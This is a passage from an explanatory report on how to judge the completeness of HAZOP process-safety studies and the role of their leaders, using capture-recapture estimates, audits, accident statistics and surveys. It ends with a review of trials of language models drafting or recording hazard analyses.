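The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard formula for the sampling error gives a 95 per cent range of about 50 to 70 hazards in total. The teams have already found 50, so they may have missed anywhere from none to 20. A company can still use the result, since it would be unwise to treat either study as finished when the best guess is that the weaker one found half of the hazards.

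The estimated total depends on which entries the reader matches. If A wrote "loss of flow from tank A" and B wrote "pump A trips", one reader will call them the same hazard and another won't. A strict reader might find only 15 matches in the lists above, which gives a total of 80 hazards, 25 of them missed by both teams. A lenient reader might find 25 matches, which gives a total of 48, with only three missed. Two readers should therefore match the entries independently, without knowing which team wrote which, using a rule set in advance, for example that entries match if the same safeguard would prevent both. Entries that describe no real hazard must be removed first, because an imaginary hazard usually appears on only one list and so inflates the total.

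### When two teams think alike

The formula assumes that whether A finds a hazard is independent of whether B does. Real teams break this assumption, usually because both find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones. The large overlap between their lists then makes the analysis look more complete than it is.

The invented figures for the four steps from question to record show how badly the formula can underestimate the number of hazards that remain. Half of the plant's 60 hazards were familiar, with a 77 per cent chance of reaching the report, and half were obscure, with an 18 per cent chance. With those chances, two teams would find about 28 hazards each and have about 19 in common, from which the formula estimates a total of 43. The teams would have found 38 different hazards between them, so the formula implies that five remain. The actual number is 22, of which about 20 are obscure.

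A shared leader makes matters worse, since the same person prepares both studies. Suppose that 15 of the 60 hazards involve timing, and that the leader has removed EARLY, LATE, BEFORE and AFTER from the guide words for both teams. Neither team will find a timing hazard except by chance. If each team finds 30 of the other 45 hazards, with 20 in common, the formula gives a total of 45, which is the number of hazards that the leader's questions could uncover. The estimate omits the 15 timing hazards because they appear on neither list.

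Leaders influence teams in subtler ways too. Griffith, Fuller and Northcraft (1998), in *Facilitator influence in group support systems*, describe a paradox in which a facilitator needs influence to help a group, but that influence changes what the group produces. They warn that facilitators may bias a group unintentionally, and they think strict impartiality may be too much to expect. The anchoring that Baybutt describes could therefore steer both teams away from the same hazards, even if every guide word stays on the list.

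The table compares these cases with the one in which the formula works, giving hazards as whole numbers. In the last row, the teams have opposite strengths, so hazards that are obscure to one team are familiar to the other.

| Case (60 real hazards in each) | A finds | B finds | In common | Found in all | Estimated total | Estimated missed | Really missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams independent | 40 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
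| Half the hazards obscure to both teams | 28 | 28 | 19 | 38 | 43 | 5 | 22 |
| Same leader, who drops the timing words | 30 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 45 | 5 | 20 |
| Teams with opposite strengths | 28 | 28 | 8 | 49 | 99 | 51 | 11 |

In the last case the estimate is far too high. A company might come near this case by sending a team of designers and then a team of operators. The teams would find few hazards in common, so the formula would give a high estimate of undiscovered hazards, even though the two teams had together found more than four-fifths of the total. Since the pair of teams that produces the worst estimate also finds the most hazards, a company concerned mainly with safety should choose two teams that are as different as possible and ignore the formula.

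A checklist that both teams use has much the same effect as a shared leader, but it is easier to correct for. In the earlier example, the teams listed 40 and 30 hazards, with 20 in common. If 10 of those 20 came straight from a shared checklist, they are not evidence of the teams' ability to find hazards for themselves. Without them, the lists have 30 and 20 hazards with 10 in common, which gives an estimated total of 60. Adding the checklist's 10 back makes 70, so the estimate of what both teams missed doubles from 10 to 20. This correction can be made later if a scribe notes where each hazard came from.

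According to Bridges and Massello, every team misses 10 to 20 per cent of the scenarios another team would catch. If teams were independent, each would find 80 to 90 per cent of all the hazards, and two teams together would miss only 1 to 4 per cent, which seems implausibly low. Colleagues who run studies together presumably learn to ask similar questions, so their findings would overlap heavily whether they found nearly everything or shared the same blind spots.

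A third team can tell these apart if it has a different leader and a different checklist. In the case of the missing timing words, the formula gives an estimate of only five remaining hazards. A third team whose leader kept those words, and that found two-thirds of every kind of hazard, would report about 13 new ones. That would be enough to show that the first two teams shared a gap, and the subjects of the new entries would show where it was.

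### Comparing leaders without knowing the total

Comparing leaders by experiment is easier in one respect than estimating a study's completeness, because the experimenter doesn't need to know the true number of hazards. If leader A finds 40 valid hazards and leader B finds 30 in the same plant, A has found a third more, whether the plant has 60 hazards or 600. The experimenter would still need an agreed way to discard invalid entries and weight the rest by severity, so that one explosion counts for more than several spoiled batches.

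The harder problem is the number of studies needed. Teams under equally good leaders will still differ, for example because one includes an operator with thirty years on the unit. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points in the share of hazards found. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 25-point advantage for skilled leaders, an experiment would need six or seven studies in each group. If the real advantage is 10 points, it would need about 36 in each group. With five people per study and two days of meetings, the larger experiment would take 720 person-days, not counting the leaders and scribes. Each group would also need many different leaders, because comparing one good leader with one poor one would show only how those two people differ. The amount of labour required may be the main reason nobody seems to have tried it.

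A company can learn something about its own leaders at much lower cost by repeating part of a finished study. If the plant was divided into fifty parts, for example, the company can choose ten at random and give them to a second leader with a new team, the same drawings and a blank worksheet. This adds about a fifth to the cost of the meetings. The company has to choose the parts after the first team has finished, so that the first leader can't take extra care with them.

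## What audits, accident reports and practitioner surveys show

Repeating part of a study takes people away from their normal work, so few managers will want to do it often. Companies and regulators already have evidence that is easier to collect, in audits of finished studies, accident records and the opinions of participants. This evidence shows fairly well how studies go wrong, but it is much less useful for judging whether a better facilitator would have prevented the mistakes.

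### What companies check

In the early 1990s, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wanted to know whether it could check the quality of offshore operators' HAZOP studies. Operators used these studies to support their safety cases, the documents in which they argue that risks to staff are as low as reasonably practicable. As part of this work, *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, by Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, reports a survey of ten operating companies. The researchers interviewed seven contacts and sent all ten companies a questionnaire. Because the sample was small, they give the answers in bands such as "a minority" or "a large majority".

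A large majority of the companies vetted any leader they hired from outside, and a minority restricted the job to a list of named people. Only small minorities then assessed the leader or put an observer in the meetings. The most common check was a review of the output by an experienced person, and a minority had no check. An experienced reviewer can spot a wrong consequence or a vague action in the worksheet, but not a late pump that nobody mentioned.

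A small minority of companies recorded only the items that needed action, which left the reviewer very little to read. Others also recorded hazards that the design already dealt with, or made an entry for every guide word. Rushton and colleagues conclude that incomplete recording seriously weakens quality assurance. Practice may have improved since.

The survey also found problems that even a competent leader cannot fix. Some companies let the project engineer decide whether a small modification needed a study. Rushton and colleagues found little evidence that the size of a modification indicates how dangerous it is. If the engineer wrongly decides that a new valve is too minor to study, the company does not appoint a leader.

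Auditors need criteria for judging a study as well as a record of it. Rouhiainen (1990), in *The quality assessment of safety analysis*, developed a checklist for judging how a team carried out its analysis. Several assessors independently applied it to the same analysis, and Rouhiainen compared the deficiencies they found with incidents and accidents in the analysed activity. He concluded that the checklist can reveal deficiencies, and treated this as a basis for further work. The comparison with incidents is the valuable part because it uses evidence from outside the report. To learn about leaders this way, researchers would have to score many studies and check whether the same leaders' studies kept scoring badly.

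### Mistakes that consultants keep seeing

Audits of single studies rarely become public, but consultants sometimes publish what they have learned from many. Miller and Lakhani (2025), in *PHAs*, describe ten common misses in process hazard analyses. One is to write only "potential overpressurization" on the worksheet. That phrase covers both a vessel at 1.3 times its maximum allowable working pressure, which may bulge but will probably hold, and one at 3.5 times, which will almost certainly fail. An engineer who receives the worksheet can't tell whether the vessel needs closer inspection or is likely to explode.

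The table covers seven of their misses. The last column is a judgement about the leader's part in each, which Miller and Lakhani do not assess.

| Miss | What goes wrong | Could the leader have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at overpressure | Nobody works out how high the pressure goes or what breaks | Yes, by asking what happens next |
| Discharge point of a relief device | The team relies on the device without asking where it vents | Yes, with one more question |
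| Small leaks | A pinhole in a rupture disk, for example, lets pressure build up behind it, so the disk may not burst when it should | Yes, if someone present knows the equipment |
| Previous incidents | The team discusses them but leaves them out of the record | Yes, with the scribe's help |
| Changes to the plant | The team overlooks hazards that earlier changes introduced | Partly, as the site must have kept records of the changes |
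| "Double jeopardy" | The team dismisses an accident because two things would have to fail | Yes, by keeping severe scenarios open |
| Missing people | No operator is there to describe how the plant really runs | Partly, as the leader can postpone but a manager must release the staff |

Deciding when a team can dismiss a scenario as double jeopardy takes the most judgement. In BSI's two-pump example, the team might say that a stopped pump A is harmless because the low-flow trip would have to fail too. But the trip could have been broken for months without anyone noticing, so the two failures need not happen on the same day. A leader can't ban the argument, though, because a plant with 200 components has 19,900 possible pairs, too many for any team to discuss.

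Miller and Lakhani recommend starting from the severe consequence, assuming it has happened, and asking what would detect it or limit the harm. In their example, nobody can think of what would make a compressor vibrate until it leaks, but the discussion may still lead the team to vibration sensors and gas detectors. Bridges and Massello also tell leaders to ask about consequences early, but in order to drop minor scenarios quickly. A leader could sensibly ask for both reasons.

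Leaders could have prevented most of the misses in the table, which suggests that many have room to improve. But Miller and Lakhani don't say how often each miss occurs or how many studies they looked at. Most of their remedies also concern what the team writes down, and wording problems are the easiest for a reader to see. Hazards that nobody raised leave no entry to criticise, so any such list is likely to under-represent them.

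### Comparing a study with what happened later

Faults that appear once a plant is running can show what the study missed. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) follows a Danish batch distillation unit from design to commissioning. Besides the share of hazards found, the paper proposes measuring completeness by the share of the expected loss that the analysis accounts for.

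The share of hazards a team finds can differ greatly from the share of expected loss those hazards account for. Suppose a plant has nine hazards that each cost £1,000 a year on average and a tenth that costs £91,000 a year. A team that finds only the nine small ones has found 90 per cent of the hazards but 9 per cent of the expected loss. Its leader would still rank highly if leaders were judged by the number of hazards their teams found.

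Taylor and colleagues pair completeness with "discrimination", the proportion of identified risk sources that later prove to be real. Without the second measure, a team could seem thorough by listing everything that might go wrong, and engineers would then spend their time on imaginary problems.

The HAZOP meetings for the unit took three people two six-hour days, or 36 person-hours. Ad hoc checks during commissioning led the engineers to add safety equipment that the initial analysis had overlooked. Nobody led the meetings as IEC 61882 describes. The team chose a secretary for each meeting, who both enforced the procedure and wrote the record. The team consisted of the design engineer in charge of the project, the plant's safety officer and two risk analysts, with no operator. A separate leader, an operator or better information might each have helped, but a single case can't show which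 would have helped most.

A plant's first weeks also test only part of a HAZOP study, because commissioning exposes frequent faults, while a rare explosion might not occur for thirty years. Taylor and colleagues accept this and call their account a "Half Term Report". They state which risks they left out, including incidents during repair and maintenance. This follows the advice in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (Taylor, 1981) that analysts should know which types of hazard they have not investigated.

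In his 1985 Finnish doctoral dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas tested HAZOP more systematically, alongside a method for analysing work tasks. He had people analyse the same object independently, compared their findings with those of other methods, and checked them against actual accidents. The methods produced a lot of useful information but had obvious gaps in identifying what contributes to accidents. He attributes many of the omissions to search procedures that work more like heuristics than algorithms, in that they leave choices to the user and so may not give everyone the same result.

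Suokas's explanation makes it plausible that the leader matters, because the leader makes many of those choices in a HAZOP study. He proposes changing both the training of analysts and the search procedures. A stricter procedure would leave less for the leader's skill to affect, so a better leader isn't necessarily the best remedy.

### Judging a study after the accident

For *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected 51 incident descriptions from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a databank. They judged whether HAZOP or one of three other methods would have identified each contributor to an incident in a plant-wide analysis. Overall, the methods had a validity of 0.55, which means roughly that they would have identified 55 per cent of the contributors. Validity was 0.66 for physical equipment, 0.49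 for human actions, and 0.33 for management and information.

If these figures are right, even a team that applied the methods properly would miss nearly half of what leads to accidents, which would limit how much any leader could achieve. The hardest contributors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and operators misdiagnosing the state of the process. A good leader could make sure the team discusses maintenance, but HAZOP's guide words do little to prompt discussion of operators misreading a situation.

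Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues more broadly that HAZOP and similar tools rest on assumptions about accidents that are no longer complete, given how much computers, people's roles and the scale of production have changed. Leveson developed a rival method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions. The low figure for management and information is consistent with this argument, but that figure covers four methods together, and the incidents date from the 1980s or earlier.

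Judgements like these are vulnerable to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was easy to foresee once you know it happened. Suppose an assessor reads that pump A started late on a cold morning and the reactor exploded. Asked whether a HAZOP study would have found this, the assessor will think of applying the guideword LATE to the transfer and answer yes. A real team would have met that question among hundreds of others, with nothing to mark it as the important one. The true figure for an ordinary study may therefore be below 0.55. However, a real team knows its plant, while the assessor has only a written description, which could partly offset the bias.

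One remedy is to repeat the study with people who have not heard about the accident. A company could give a leader and team at another site the drawings from the day before the accident and ask them to examine that part of the plant along with several others. If they find the hazard, the original team could have found it too. With eight teams under different leaders, the company could also learn whether some leaders' teams find it more reliably. This would cost far less than a full experiment because each team would need only a day or two, but the accident must be obscure enough that engineers elsewhere haven't read about it.

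### What accident statistics can't show

*Ensuring HAZOP Quality*, the conference abstract that calls for clearer criteria for good studies, cites an accident figure in support. It says the US Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated offshore oil and gas, found that "hazard identification" was a contributing cause of 13 per cent of 1,443 incidents. The figure comes from a rule MMS proposed in the Federal Register (2009), and the original is less relevant to HAZOP than the abstract suggests.

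The Minerals Management Service (MMS) studied 1,443 incidents on the US outer continental shelf from 2001 to 2007 and counted how many involved each of four elements of safety management. "Hazards Analysis" contributed to 185 incidents (12.8 per cent), operating procedures to 481, mechanical integrity to 475 and management of change to 108.

MMS defines hazards analysis to include both the analysis of a whole facility and "job hazard analysis", a check of a single task such as a crane lift. In its review of major accidents, MMS lists the lack of a job hazard analysis before work began, or of written procedures, as one contributing cause. Failing to do a job hazard analysis is not a failure by a HAZOP leader. Some of the facilities may also never have had a study, because existing regulations didn't specifically address hazards analysis, which is why MMS wanted the new rule. The 13 per cent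 therefore can't be read as the share of incidents due to poor HAZOP studies, let alone poor leaders.

The share also depends heavily on which events MMS counted.

| Events that MMS reviewed | Number of events | Involving hazards analysis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents, 2001–2007 | 1,443 | 185 | 13% |
| Panel reports on selected major accidents, 2000–2007 | 33 | 19 | 58% |
| Spills of more than 50 barrels unrelated to weather, 2001–2007 | About 60 | 4 | About 7% |

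The panels investigated serious accidents, and longer investigations are more likely to find a weak or missing analysis. Many of the deaths and injuries also happened during routine tasks such as drilling and lifting, where a job hazard analysis would have applied. Quoting only the 58 per cent could make hazard analysis seem vital, and quoting only the 7 per cent could make it seem unimportant, but neither figure measures leaders' competence.

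Duguid, a consultant, spent 15 years building a database of 1,000 major incidents. In *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (2008), Duguid coded 38 per cent of them as involving a HAZOP study that was "unsatisfactory or absent". The share fell from 60 per cent for 1940–1969 to 40 per cent in the 1970s, 37 in the 1980s, 33 in the 1990s and 27 in 2000–2005. The figures for the earliest and latest periods are less reliable because those periods have fewer than half as many incidents as the decades between.

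The code puts missing studies and poor ones in the same category, so the fall could mean that teams got better at HAZOP or that more plants had a study. In the petroleum industry, the share dropped from 40 to 15 per cent after the 1970s, while in the chemical industry it barely moved, from 45 to 43 per cent. Duguid takes the contrast as evidence that HAZOP works and that the chemical industry lags behind. He may be right, but if most of those chemical plants had no study, they would gain more from holding studies than from training better leaders.

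ICI developed HAZOP only in the 1960s, so almost none of the plants in the 1940–1969 group can have had a study. If Duguid had applied the code to every plant without one, it would cover nearly all of the group's incidents, not 60 per cent. He presumably applied it only where he thought a study would have helped, a judgement he had to make knowing how each accident happened.

The same problem affects his estimate that an adequate HAZOP study would have picked up 70 per cent of the design errors. After an accident, a study that missed the error is easily judged inadequate, which makes the claim true almost by definition. Suokas and Pyy, who also worked backwards from incidents, put design errors among the hardest contributors to identify. They may define design errors differently from Duguid, whose examples include a missing high-temperature alarm, which a team should notice fairly easily.

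Bridges and Massello estimate that 80 per cent of catastrophic accidents happen outside routine operation. Duguid's figure is lower, at 45 per cent of his incidents, although he also recommends telling operators that it is more than half. On either figure, a leader who spends all the time on normal operation is neglecting a major source of accidents.

### The missing comparison group

Even a complete record of accidents would leave out the plants that had none. Suppose investigators began to record who had led each plant's HAZOP study, and found that 70 of 100 accidents followed studies led by someone without a certificate. If 70 per cent of all studies had such leaders, the accident rate would be the same with or without a certificate. If only 40 per cent did, plants with uncertified leaders would have had 3.5 times the accident rate of the others. An accident database can show how many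 accidents followed studies with uncertified leaders, but not what share of all studies had such leaders, because it leaves out studies that were not followed by an accident.

A comparison group could still mislead, because companies may send their best HAZOP leaders to their most dangerous plants. A fair comparison has to match plants by size, age and the materials they handle, and accidents are so rare that few companies have enough plants to make one alone.

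The Process Improvement Institute, Bridges's firm, says that when its conditions are met well, the accidents that do occur can be found in the HAZOP report, a stronger claim than any of these databases can support. The conditions include a fully competent leader and scribe, expert team members, reasonably current drawings and procedures, and separate study of start-up, shutdown and on-line maintenance. The firm says that when studies have missed scenarios, the usual reason is that a client did not agree to extra work such as a study of start-up.

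The firm has led thousands of studies, so it has had many chances to notice exceptions, but it doesn't say how many accidents it checked. It can also explain away any accident scenario a study missed by deciding afterward that a condition had not been met well. An outside reviewer could test the claim by having one person score the conditions for each study without knowing about the accidents, and another search the worksheets for each accident scenario.

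Checking the HAZOP worksheet would also improve individual investigations. Miller and Lakhani point out that a previous incident means either that the team had not identified the hazard or that a safeguard failed or was never a real safeguard. If a tank overflows and the worksheet has no entry for it, an investigator can ask whether the leader kept the guideword MORE for the tank's level, who was in the room and how late in the day the team reached the tank. If the entry lists an alarm that turned out not to work, the investigator can ask whether the leader let the team assume that it did. If the entry recommends an alarm that nobody fitted, the team did its job, and the investigator can ask the manager why he or she ignored the recommendation.

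Investigators should be careful with the first of these cases, because someone who knows about the overflow can always find a moment when the leader should have asked another question. Leaders cut thousands of discussions short, nearly always without harm. A fair investigator would therefore also look at how the leader handled several parts of the plant where nothing went wrong. If the leader hurried the team through all of them, that would be much better evidence of poor leadership than one row missing from the worksheet.

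### What practitioners say

Participants in HAZOP studies can describe what a worksheet leaves out, such as an operator who stopped talking after the first morning. In *Rethinking HAZOP Leadership*, Morrison surveyed 35 leaders, scribes and team members from sectors including oil and gas, chemical manufacturing and distilling. Of these, 23 (66 per cent) considered a leader's interpersonal skills as important as technical competence, and nine (26 per cent) considered them more important.

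Morrison also sorted the written answers into themes. Respondents said that leaders who communicated clearly, listened actively and stayed neutral drew in more of the team. They associated leaders who lacked these skills with missed opportunities and people losing interest. These answers fit the model in which a team misses a hazard because the person who knows about it never speaks, but they don't show how many hazards teams miss this way.

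Morrison also reports that 96 per cent of participants wanted interpersonal skills included in leader training. That figure is impossible if all 35 participants answered, since 33 would be 94 per cent and 34 would be 97. It would be correct if between 23 and 28 people answered and all but one said yes. Otherwise it is an error. The difference hardly matters, because it is easy to agree that training should cover one more useful thing. A more informative question would be whether people would give up a day of practice with guide words for a day on handling difficult meetings.

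Respondents were also judging their own trade. Leaders have an obvious reason to say that a leader's skills matter, and scribes or team members who hope to lead one day may have the same reason. Morrison is a certified HAZOP leader, and the survey was part of a dissertation for a master's degree that Risktec runs with Liverpool John Moores University. Risktec published the article and also sells training for leaders. These interests don't make the answers wrong, and Morrison calls them "indicative rather than definitive", which is fair for a survey of 35 people.

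Survey answers also depend on how the question is put. Rushton and colleagues asked their ten offshore companies which features of a HAZOP study especially need scrutiny, without offering a list of answers. Only a small minority named the calibre of the leader, while a somewhat larger group named the follow-up of actions. People asked about studies in general may think of something other than the leader first. Rushton and colleagues rightly warn against reading much into which unprompted answer was most common, since they surveyed only ten companies.

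Practitioners, like auditors, are poor judges of a HAZOP study's completeness because they don't know what they missed. However, team members know whether they thought of a hazard and kept quiet about it, which an auditor can't learn from a report.

A better survey would ask team members, anonymously and within a week of the study, whether they had held anything back and why. One might answer that the discussion had moved on, and another that the plant manager was in the room. If a company collected these answers after every study and grouped them by leader, it could see, without waiting for an accident, whether some leaders' teams hold back more often than others.

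## Language models as assistants, scribes or leaders in hazard studies

People hold back in hazard studies because they are tired, wary of the manager or waiting for a turn to speak. None of these affects a language model, a program that generates text in response to a written request. Siddique (2026) reports in *The Competence Shadow* that some vendors and consultants claim AI can cut the effort of certifying a system by 60 to 80 per cent.

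In a HAZOP study, a language model could draft hazards for the team to review, record what the team says, or lead the discussion. Each job needs separate evidence that the model can do it, because a model that writes tidy worksheet entries may be unable to notice that the operator has stopped talking.

### Drafting hazards

In an early trial, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of a water heater. They used Leveson's method, STPA, whose prompts, such as "too early" and "not provided", work much like HAZOP guide words. When asked whether the water could get too hot if the controller opened the inflow valve too early, ChatGPT answered no. It added that the valve doesn't affect the temperature of the water leaving the tank, but the incoming water has a cooling effect.

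The two researchers judged the answers word by word. Of the 78 answers, 50 contained something correct and useful, and 46 contained something incorrect. About 11 per cent of the words were incorrect for the simplest heater and 36 per cent for the most complex one, which is still far simpler than a chemical plant. The researchers wrote every question, so ChatGPT did the work of a team member rather than a leader. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

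Trials over the next two years gave mixed results. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied ChatGPT to an emergency braking system and an electricity management system, and concluded that it may be inadequate without human intervention. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of slides from MIT's STPA group, PSAS, ChatGPT produced no hazard that met the method's definition of one. Siddique reports that Charalampidou and colleagues found in 2024 that about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 generated needed expert correction. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini work alone and found weaknesses in both.

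Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the trial closest to an ordinary HAZOP study, reported in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping and instrumentation diagram and the same prompt, then compared the worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. A worksheet can therefore look much like an expert's even when most of its scenarios are invalid, so a manager who checks studies by skimming the reports could miss the errors.

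Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate, only about 13 of them would be valid, and an engineer would have to find and reject the other 21. The models also leaned heavily towards procedural safeguards, such as telling an operator to check something, when a trip or a relief valve might be more dependable. Llama's worksheets cost about one US cent each, but the engineer's time would cost much more.

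Better prompts help, though perhaps not enough. The Chemical Engineer's *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* describes how the tool HAZOP.AI improved dramatically in a week as its developers tuned the instructions, though it still occasionally produced failure modes that weren't credible. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, tried elaborate prompts on a portable water production unit, had system experts review the output, and still advise caution in places.

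A much more favourable result shows why it matters how people judge the output. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o analyse an aircraft's wheel brakes. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of its 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of its 50 loss scenarios as correct and useful. But 22 of those scenarios were linked to other systems' hazards that the researchers had included in the prompt. One was a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting data. The judges rated all 22 as correct and useful, although a satellite fault is irrelevant to aircraft brake design. The example also came from a published handbook, which GPT-4o may have seen in training, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge.

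Lee and colleagues' validity rates and these ratings are shares of the models' output. They resemble the measure that Taylor and colleagues called discrimination, and they don't show what share of a plant's hazards a model found. A model that listed only three hazards, all of them real, for a plant with 60 would score 100 per cent.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 cases from the car industry's hazard analyses. All the cases concern one malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Another language model scored the answers against the engineers' versions, and its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180. The models usually identified who was at risk, but none scored above 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, for matching the chain of events the engineers had described.

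The models often left out details of the situation. In one case, the engineers described a car travelling downhill that hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a straight urban road and omitted the distance. The scenario printed by Wu and colleagues gives the distance but doesn't mention a slope, so the model could hardly have known about the hill, though the engineers who held the original workshop presumably did. A HAZOP team has the same advantage over a model that sees only the drawings, since its members may know, for example, that pump A is slow on cold mornings.

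The models were even worse at rating risk. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 for assigning the safety class that determines how strict a car's safety requirements must be. Five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt did worse than a short set of hand-written rules. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the models wrongly put 41 per cent of the cases that needed special safety measures into the class that needs none, up from 15 per cent. Bridges and Massello advise leaders to press for an early judgement of risk, but a leader who took that judgement from a model could end a discussion too soon.

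Software is more useful for making sure that somebody asks every question. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool in which ordinary program code creates a blank entry for each of the four ways each control action can be unsafe. A language model must fill the entry with a hazard or a reason why none applies. A HAZOP version would have an entry for LATE against the transfer of A, unless the leader had dropped that guideword. Tetteh and colleagues mainly scored the tool with a scanner that looks for particular wording, so their results don't show whether the hazards are real.

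They also found that two models' lists are hard to compare. Their tool at first reported total disagreement between models that had merely given the same controllers different names. Later, a program that compared meanings found 43 to 61 percentage points more matches than one that compared words. If a company treated two models as two teams and used capture–recapture to estimate how many hazards both had missed, the estimate would depend mostly on the matching rule.

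### Who searches first

Even a model that misses most hazards could help if it finds some that the team doesn't. Suppose a team working alone would find 60 per cent of a plant's hazards and a model would find 30 per cent. If they search separately and their mistakes are independent, they both miss 0.4 × 0.7 = 28 per cent, so together they find 72 per cent. The total would be only 60 per cent if the team also found every hazard the model did, and 90 per cent if they found no hazards in common.

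In a plant with 60 hazards, the team would find 36 and the model would add about seven. At the best validity rate in Lee and colleagues' trial, the model's list would have about 49 entries, 31 of them wrong. Reviewing the list might take an hour or two, which is worthwhile if one of the seven added hazards is an explosion.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses the same arithmetic to defend using imperfect models. If a laboratory researcher finds 80 per cent of hazards and a model finds 70 per cent, together they find 94 per cent. If fatigue cuts the researcher's share to 50 per cent, the pair still find 85 per cent. These are projections, and Radpour accepts that they depend on the researcher and the model making different mistakes and on people acting on the model's suggestions. A model doesn't get tired, which supports the assumption that their mistakes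 differ. But it learned from published text, so it probably does best on well-known hazards, which the team is also likely to find.

Siddique doubts that people get this benefit when they read the model's draft before searching for themselves. He divides competence in safety engineering into five dimensions:

- domain knowledge, such as the physics of the system;
- knowledge of safety standards;
- operational experience of how systems really fail;
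- understanding of the context in which people will use the system;
- judgement of risk.

For example, an unexpected movement of a robot's arm is minor in a supervised factory cell but could be critical in the home of someone with dementia. Siddique thinks models are good at standards-based work and weak on experience, context and judgement. A model's draft therefore covers some kinds of hazard and omits others, and people who start from it tend to omit the same ones. He calls this narrowing the "competence shadow" and attributes it to four mechanisms. His estimates below are for a moderate case.

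| Mechanism | Effect on people reviewing the draft | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The draft sets the idea of what counts as a hazard | 80% of the possible hazards |
| Attention allocation bias | Checking the entries takes up most of the effort | 30% of effort for finding new hazards |
| Confidence asymmetry | People doubt a hazard that the model didn't list | 70% of such findings |
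| Time compression | Managers shorten the study because the draft was quick | 60% of the time |

Baybutt's warning about anchoring applies to the scope-framing row. In the two-pump example, a draft might list a stopped pump, a blocked line and a leak. The team would check all three carefully but might never ask whether pump A could start late.

Siddique multiplies the four figures together, which gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10. On his estimates, reviewers keep only a tenth of their usual ability to find hazards missing from the draft. If M is the model's share of hazards, H is the team's share when working alone and f is the fraction of its ability that remains, then:

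Share found = M + (1 − M) × f × H

If M is 0.30, H is 0.60 and f is 0.10, the share found is 34 per cent, compared with the 60 per cent the team would find without the model.

The exact figure is unreliable because, according to Siddique, nobody has measured these values in safety engineering. His estimate that engineers spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort checking the draft is also a guess. The formula assumes that a team with 30 per cent of the effort finds 30 per cent as many hazards, but the first hour probably turns up more hazards than the fifth, which would make the loss look too large. The formula also assumes that reviewers accept every real hazard in the draft, which would make the loss look too small if they reject some.

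The argument also holds under milder assumptions. If each mechanism reduced the team's ability by only 10 per cent, the share found would be 58 per cent, still slightly less than the team would find alone. To match the team working alone, the reviewers would have to keep about 71 per cent of their ability to find what the draft missed. An experiment could test whether they do.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. Siddique cites Dell'Acqua and colleagues' field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Radpour cites medical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent. Neither involved a team looking for hazards.

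Siddique compares four ways of dividing the work. The middle column gives his own results for people who find 85 per cent of hazards alone and a model that finds 65 per cent. The last column applies his formulas and estimates to one person who finds 60 per cent alone and a model that finds 30 per cent.

| Way of working | Siddique's example | 60% and 30% case |
|---|---|---|
| Model drafts, people review | 68% | 34% |
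| People and model search separately, then merge their lists | 88% | 68% |
| People do the analysis, model helps with formatting and documents | 84% | 59% |
| People search first, model then suggests additions | 90% | 66% |

The 68 per cent for separate searches is lower than the 72 per cent calculated earlier because Siddique assumes some shared blind spots. His 88 per cent also makes separate searches look better than they should, because it assumes three people, while his figure for reviewing a draft assumes one. With one person, his formula gives 84 per cent for separate searches, less than the 85 per cent that the person would find alone. That can't be right, since adding a second list never removes a hazard from the first. The formula seems to subtract blind spots that the 85 per cent should already reflect.

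Separate searches also lose their advantage if managers use the model as a reason to shorten the meetings. Suppose they cut the team's time by 40 per cent and the share of hazards it finds falls in proportion, from 60 to 36 per cent. The team and model together would then find 55 per cent, less than the team would find alone with its full time.

Better models weaken Siddique's objection. On his estimates, once a model can find about 57 per cent of the hazards alone, its draft does no harm to a team that finds 60 per cent unaided. But the team and the same model would find more by searching separately, about 83 per cent between them if their mistakes were independent.

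A cautious leader could have the team examine each part from a blank worksheet before showing them the model's list. The scribe should mark the entries that came from the model because, as Siddique points out, a worksheet that records careful thinking can look identical to one containing a model's entries that people merely accepted.

### Recording the discussion

Siddique treats documentation as supporting work that a model can do without affecting people's search for hazards, and estimates that the model saves 30 per cent of the time spent on supporting work. He allows for a 3 per cent chance that analysis and supporting work cannot be kept separate, which barely changes his estimate of the share of hazards found. Raising that chance to 15 per cent lowers the estimate from 84 to about 80 per cent.

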